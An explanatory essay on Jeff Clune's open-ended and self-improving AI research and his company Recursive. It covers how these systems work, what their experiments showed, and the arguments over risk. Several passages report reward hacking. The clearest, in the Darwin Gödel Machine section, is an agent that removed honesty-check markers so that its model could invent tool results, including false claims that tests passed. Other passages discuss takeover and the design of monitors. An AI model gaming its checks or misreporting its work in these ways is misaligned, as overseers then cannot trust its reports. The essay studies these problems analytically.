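1. **Mutation.** When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET may copy the course and change some of its numbers, for example by widening the gaps. It keeps a new course only if an existing agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score means that the course is too hard for now, and a higher one means that it is too easy. POET runs up to 20 courses at once and drops the oldest to make room.
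2. **Training.** Each agent practises on its own course. The training method tries 512 random variations of the network's weights and shifts the weights towards those that scored well.
3. **Transfer.** POET regularly tests agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent beats the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

One POET run shows why transferring agents between courses matters. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up and jump. A copy of this agent then replaced the crouching agent on the flat course. After 3,000 rounds of training, it scored 349, while the crouching agent scored 309 with the same amount of training.

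Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had solved and trained new agents on them directly. On three courses with a single type of obstacle, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents had learned to stand still in front of an obstacle until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling. In a second comparison, the team trained agents on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but not for the harder two. POET solved no courses at the hardest level when the team switched off transfer.

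The comparison somewhat favours POET, because the team chose the test courses from those POET had already solved. POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course specified in advance. The step-by-step training also got only as much computation as POET spent on the line of courses leading to the target, excluding the other courses POET was running at the same time. The no-transfer result is stronger evidence, since it compares POET with a version of itself.

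POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. According to the follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original still did not balance creativity and optimisation well.

### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

An algorithm that can generate any task has a different problem, which is that most of those tasks are pointless. A household robot could spend forever learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways. Each arrangement would be new and learnable, so POET's test of difficulty would not exclude it. Researchers have tried to define "interesting" with formulas, but agents found ways to score well with trivial variations. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

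Clune is the senior author of *OMNI*, which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that the model has learned from people's writing what they find interesting. The method first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives the language model a list of what the agent can already do and prompts it to identify which other tasks are interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the method multiplies the agent's chance of practising it by 0.001.

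The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The team mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
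|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By changes in success rate | 55 | 9 |
| By changes in success rate and the language model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The third agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and most people would agree that collecting five pieces of wood is much like collecting one. The result shows that a language model can recognise repetition, but it is weaker evidence that the model can recognise a promising new idea.

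In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let the language model create the tasks as well. The model reads descriptions of related successes and failures from the archive and proposes a new task in English. It then writes code for the simulated world, the reward function and a separate test of success. A check compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it. If the robot fails, the model can revise the code, for example by changing the reward function or simplifying the world.

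In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After failing to push a box onto a moving platform, it later got platform tasks that involved no pushing. A longer run produced 200 rounds of tasks without training the robot, on the assumption that it would succeed every time. Removing either the archive or the judgement of whether a task was interesting made the tasks less varied.

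The automatic test of success was less reliable. The 50 participants in a study agreed with it 72.7% of the time. The archive therefore probably contains failures recorded as successes, and new tasks build on them. Faldor and colleagues also measured progress by counting the solved tasks that a language model rated as interesting, so this measure may miss the same things the judge misses.

In both systems, the language model's judgement serves as an objective, because it determines what the agent practises and what enters the archive. The goal is now specified in a prompt and the model's training data, where it is harder to inspect than in a reward machine. Goodhart's law could also apply. Neither system trains its task generator to get high ratings from the judge, which reduces the risk, but a long search could still fill the archive with whatever the judge wrongly rates as interesting.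 A run of 200 rounds is too short to rule this out.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the next system, the search changes the AI agent's own program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), on which Clune is one of the two senior authors, replaces the proof with a test.

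The process starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model analyses the parent's test logs and proposes an improvement to its program.
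3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The self-improvement is limited to the program around the language model. The model never changes, and neither do the rules for choosing parents and running the archive. Over 80 rounds, the agents added more precise editing tools, made several attempts at a problem and used a model to select the best attempt.

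The scores come from two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which contains problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

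The comparisons between versions are still informative, since all of them used the same tests. The Polyglot figures below are for a 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent continues | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

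The third row shows the test of self-improvement, in which the starting agent made every change. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so more than half of the gain did not depend on agents getting better at improving agents. Removing the archive reduced the gain much more, because one bad change could spoil all the agents that came after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

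Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with different language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers treat both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot gain is too small to show much.

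### An agent that gamed a check on its honesty

The researchers also tried to use the system to fix a form of dishonesty in which the language model falsely reported using a tool. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run the software tests and that they had all passed, although it had not run any.

To detect this, the team's program added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this behaviour and using their tools properly. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as deleting invented tool results from its output. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes to the code. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to alter them, so the model could still invent results without the check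 detecting them.

This is reward hacking, although the paper calls it "objective hacking". The team had hidden the check's code from the agents, and found that such hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code wasn't enough, because the agents still controlled the log that the check read. The driving agents that reversed through red lights to keep the lights out of the camera's view had exploited a similar weakness.

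### Improving the way an agent improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. This makes sense for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own program. Agents also cannot alter the step, written by people, that analyses an agent's results and proposes the next change.

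Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), again including Clune, removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. Each "hyperagent" has one part that does the task and another that modifies the program, and the second part can also rewrite itself. The table shows median scores on new test tasks after 100 rounds.

| Version | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Designing rewards for a robot |
|---|---|---|
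| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did about as well as the hand-adapted version without needing human customisation, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The starting score of zero for paper review is misleading, because the agent initially failed to give its answers in the required format. Part of the improvement was learning to use that format.

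The robot task also illustrates Clune's argument about fixed goals. The agents had to write a reward function that would train a four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. A reward based directly on height scored 0.348. Hyperagents usually wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system often got stuck on rewards that only taught it to stand tall.

Agents that had practised on these two tasks were also better at producing agents for a third task, grading mathematics solutions. In an extra test, almost all of this benefit came from the part that modifies the program. This is more direct evidence of learning to improve than the 2025 coding scores, but Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement. The language models and tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments.

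Other groups have also extended the 2025 system. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. A second survey, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), notes a proof that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this productivity would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine.

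### Controlling a search without a fixed goal

Clune wrote in 2019 that research on AI-generating algorithms was more dangerous than the manual path, though he still favoured pursuing it. He thought the right combination of components might suddenly start a runaway process, and that the scientist responsible might realise this only afterwards, but he considered this unlikely to happen soon. He also warned that agents competing to survive in a simulated world could learn deception or violence because these help them win, and that the resulting system could be very hard to understand. He asked whether it would be ethical to repeat the enormous suffering of evolution in simulated agents that might be able to feel.

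Clune also contributed to a 2020 collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution exploiting loopholes in researchers' instructions. The walkers that stood still to avoid falling are a mild example of this. In an ordinary project, a researcher can notice such a trick and correct the reward. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether people can predictably control systems whose purpose is to be creative. An open-ended search is useful because it finds things its designers did not foresee, which also makes it hard to list in advance what it must not do.

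An independent position paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), argues that aligning open-ended AI is a distinct problem. Standard approaches assume that people have given the AI an explicit objective, but in an open-ended system, objectives can change over time and emerge from interactions between agents, models and tools. Restrictions that worked early on may stop working, so the paper calls for people to keep updating their guidance and for safety work to come before deployment. To update the guidance, someone has to notice that it has stopped working, which is harder if the system changes faster than people can review it.

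*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) suggests borrowing methods from reinforcement learning, such as safe exploration and penalties on an agent's impact. Lindner and colleagues found problems with impact penalties, so these methods are not ready-made solutions.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the agents worked in isolated environments with strict time limits, and the archive recorded every change to their code. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but say that scaled-up versions could be. One of their ideas is to include a part that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system, and that the system cannot modify. The agent that deleted the markers never touched the code that checked it, so a protected evaluator would also need evidence that the agent cannot alter.

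## Automated AI research and Clune's case for pursuing it

The Darwin Gödel Machine produces better coding agents, but research also requires choosing a question, designing an experiment and interpreting the results. Clune and his colleagues have tried to automate this whole process for machine learning, and in 2026 he became a co-founder of a company that is attempting it on a much larger scale. He considers the technology very dangerous and has published his reasons for building it anyway.

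### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist is a program that directs several language models to produce a complete machine-learning paper. Clune developed it with researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and the University of Oxford. The team released the first version in *The AI Scientist* (2024) and a second in 2025. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe both versions in the journal *Nature*. The system works in five steps:

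1. Idea. A language model adds research ideas to an archive, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. Code. The 2024 version edits working code that a person has supplied, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The 2025 version writes its own.
3. Experiment. The 2024 version runs up to five experiments in a row and tries to repair any that crash. The 2025 version explores many variations in parallel.
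4. Paper. The system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and graphs, and looks for papers to cite.
5. Review. An "Automated Reviewer" writes five reviews, combines them and decides whether to accept the paper.

The 2025 version organizes its experiments as a tree, in which each branch is a piece of code with its results. The system debugs some of the branches that crashed and refines the most promising of the rest. It does this in four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter. The best branch from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Producing a whole paper takes from several hours to more than 15.

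Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with real conference decisions. They took the figures for human reviewers from a 2021 experiment in which two committees at another conference judged the same papers. The Automated Reviewer's figures are for 2025 papers, which its language model could not have seen in training.

| Measure | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
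| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy (average over accepted and rejected papers) | 66% | 66% |

Human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. People rejected many papers that another committee liked, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected.

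This matters because the team used the Automated Reviewer to show that newer language models write better papers. The models' release dates account for about half the variation in its scores. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) presents this trend as a scaling law for scientific quality. The trend may well be real, since a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly. But a law of scientific quality would need better evidence than one language model's ratings of other models' papers.

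### The peer-review test

The team also sought human reviews by submitting three AI-generated papers, with the organisers' permission, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop focused on negative results and reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones.

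One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned, because the field had no agreed rules for AI-written papers. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The researchers reviewed the three papers themselves and judged none good enough for the main conference. They had also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, although nobody edited the text or code. Lu and colleagues say that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good paper among them. The test shows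 that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often.

The researchers list common failures: undeveloped ideas, code that does not implement the main idea, experimental errors, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Outside evaluators found similar problems in the 2024 version. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart reported that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that it classified established techniques as new. Both evaluations used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often today's models would make the same mistakes.

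In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune describes larger plans for the system, in which communities of AI agents build on their own earlier discoveries. This would be an open-ended search with an archive of scientific findings.

### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, aims to build AI that improves itself. The company is separate from the Vector Institute, whereas the AI Scientist was partly Vector research. Recursive's chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. Clune is one of Socher's seven co-founders, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, Google's venture capital arm, which co-led the investment in the company. Four Recursive employees worked with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

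The company announced itself in May 2026 with more than $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 staff at the time, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). In July, it agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing from Amazon Web Services (Amazon, 2026).

Recursive's system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. It checks for reward hacking and differences due to chance before counting an improvement. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives results from June on three benchmarks.

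| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs that run on AI chips | 0.699 (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.754 |

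The first two improvements are each about 3%, and the third closes 18% of the gap to the estimated optimum. They are more impressive than they look because people had already worked hard on these problems. On NanoChat, the system beat a public effort involving dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. The system also beat that effort's best result when starting from a much more basic program, though Recursive notes that the underlying models may have already learned some of the public techniques.

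Socher says the company's advantage will compound as its research loops run. The June results do not test this claim, because they measure improvements to small models and chip programs, not whether these discoveries make the system a better researcher, which is what recursive self-improvement requires. Recursive also chose benchmarks with clear scores and fast experiments, and much research has neither.

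It is also unclear how much the discoveries matter outside the benchmarks. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts at a related NanoGPT task with 18 models. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* says the researchers have no strong conviction that methods developed in this kind of contest would scale up or that anyone would use them to train real models.

Recursive's later project Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop, is closer to real use. The company released it in October 2026. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, and that it leads models of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters on several coding benchmarks. The company's automated research system helped with nearly every part of the work, but because people also contributed, Flint's scores do not show how much the automation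 contributed.

### Clune's warnings before the company

Clune warned about this kind of research in his 2019 essay and his 2020 paper with Ecoffet and Lehman, long before Recursive existed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he and McIlraith wrote with others for *Science* in 2024, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems and that this could lead to human extinction. It asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also asked companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments about which safety measures they would take if their systems reached particular dangerous capabilities.

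For governments, the article recommended expert institutions with the power to act quickly, access for outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reporting. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable. Governments would also need to be ready to license the development of exceptionally dangerous systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared.

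After co-founding Recursive, Clune set out his case for building the technology in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question, and tells readers who worry about AI safety that he does too. He argues that the benefits outweigh the risks, that self-improving AI is inevitable, and that open-ended methods can help make AI safer.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

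Clune begins with present suffering, such as children dying of leukaemia, people losing their parents to Alzheimer's disease, and many lacking food, clean water or education. He thinks superintelligent AI could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damaging the environment. He expects massive disruption along the way and says society will have to rethink how it distributes resources, but he thinks the technology is likely to be "massively net beneficial".

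The argument depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the essay does not give. If the benefits are worth B and a catastrophe with probability p would cause a loss of L, then going ahead has a positive expected value only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL. For human extinction, L would include everything that people would otherwise have gone on to do, so it could be enormous, and even a small p could be too high to justify going ahead.

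A positive expected value isn't enough to justify building the technology now either, because the alternative may be to build it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits are worth 100, a catastrophe would do 1,000 worth of harm, and its probability is 5%. Going ahead is worth 95 − 50 = 45. If a delay lost a fifth of the benefits but halved the risk, waiting would be worth 78 − 25 = 53. Clune's examples do show that delay causes harm, since people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. To weigh that harm against the risk, he would also need to estimate how much safer a delay would make the technology, and he doesn't do so in the essay.

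### Is it inevitable?

Clune believes that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He wants talented people who care about safety to work on it, and he respects those who refuse.

Clune has good reason to think that others would continue without him. Perrigo (2026) reports in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic warn about the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. But even if somebody will build it eventually, people can still influence when that happens and under what rules. A new company with $650 million adds to the competition and may push its rivals to move faster. People who care about safety could also study it without trying to be the first to build the technology.

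The obvious alternative to racing is coordination, and the *Science* article that Clune signed describes what it might involve. Governments that can license and halt development can change what gets built. They might also restrict only the most dangerous step, full autonomy, which a physics professor calls "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). A law could require human approval of each new version and still allow AI to help with the research. Enforcing it would be hard because companies do this work in private and several countries would have to agree. Those are reasons to doubt that coordination would succeed, but Clune's essay doesn't discuss them and states that the technology is inevitable without defending the claim.

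Clune also has a financial interest in the answer. The AI Scientist paper states that Sakana AI did not pay him, but he co-founded Recursive, which is worth billions, and presumably owns part of it. The essay mentions his role in its first paragraph but does not discuss the money. He took his basic position at least seven years before the company was founded, which is fairly strong evidence that the money did not lead him to it.

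The stake matters more for Recursive's future decisions. If a safety problem appears, the company will have investors and a large computing contract to consider when it decides whether to slow down. Clune promises that the company will prioritise safety and expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. But the essay does not name a capability that would make the company stop or an outside body that could check, although the *Science* article called for commitments of this kind from companies.

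### Can open-ended search make AI safer?

Clune's third argument, the one closest to his own research, is that developers need to find unexpected failures in their models, and open-ended search is good at finding things nobody expected. He cites three methods as examples, including Automated Capability Discovery.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduced a method in which one language model acts as a scientist and studies another model, or a copy of itself. The scientist model looks at an archive of earlier tasks, invents a new kind of task and writes instructions for scoring the answers. The model under study attempts the task several times. If the task is interestingly different from the others, it goes into the archive with the result, and the scientist model uses both to decide what to try next.

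The researchers applied the method to GPT, Claude and Llama models and found thousands of distinct abilities and failures, including failures on tasks that looked easy for such capable models. People who checked samples of the automatic scores mostly agreed with them. The method is a useful addition to fixed benchmarks, which cover only what their designers thought of. But it can't show that no dangerous failures remain, and a scientist model may overlook the same things as the model it is studying.

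The method also only finds failures, and someone then has to fix them without causing others. Clune says such methods can help patch weaknesses automatically, and Rainbow Teaming, another of his examples, offers some support. It searches for varied prompts that make a model give unsafe answers. Retraining a model on these prompts made it much harder to attack, but a second search still found prompts that worked.

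A fix can also hide a problem without solving it, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine agent deleted the markers. Even when developers understand a failure, they need a way to catch it while the system is in use. McIlraith's monitor can do this if the failure can be written as a rule, but many of the failures in the *Science* article, such as an AI system gradually gaining influence, would be hard to write that way.

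This research can speed up both the danger and the defence. Recursive's system checks its own results for reward hacking, which is a safety measure, but the company needs the check anyway for its research to work. Clune's argument would be stronger with evidence that open-ended methods improve safety faster than capabilities, but none of his three examples measures this.

### The dispute in late 2026

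In November 2026, the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Using AI to speed up AI research in this way is a form of recursive self-improvement, though people are still involved.

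Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that the company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to emphasise acceleration. According to R&D World, another group of evaluators couldn't fully test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company deliberately limits the model's help with advanced AI research. Such limits may be sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell how fast the research is moving.

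Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said so at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, faster research leaves less time to solve this problem, and a system that designs its successors could pass the problem on to them.

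Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a slower transformation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of change in people and organisations to determine how soon AI has its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Recursive's benchmarks and METR's estimate both concern tasks with checkable answers, so neither refutes their view.

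Their view weakens the case for hurrying. If hospitals, regulators and drug trials limit how quickly cures arrive, reaching superintelligence a year earlier might bring cures forward by much less than a year. Their view is less reassuring about Christiano's scenario, because an AI system that escaped human control would not depend on institutions adopting it.

### What happened to the 2019 forecast

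In 2019, Clune forecast that an AI-generating algorithm would probably reach general AI first. His forecast is still hard to judge because today's leading models fit neither of his two paths neatly. Their makers did not have to combine hundreds of separate inventions, which was the obstacle he foresaw on the manual path.

Clune's recent systems depend on those models. The 2025 AI Scientist used OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write code. At Anthropic, too, people first built capable models and then used them to speed up research. People still design many of the tasks that models train on. invertedpassion describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to create these tasks, and in which AI agents do more and more of the work. Clune had wanted algorithms to generate the tasks from the start.

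Recursive now makes a similar forecast about a later goal. Its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, said that AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms would be the "fastest path to superintelligence". This is more plausible than the 2019 forecast was at the time, because AI already contributes to the research. But the clearest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic, a much larger company that started with conventional models. There is no public evidence yet that Clune's open-ended methods will reach superintelligence faster.
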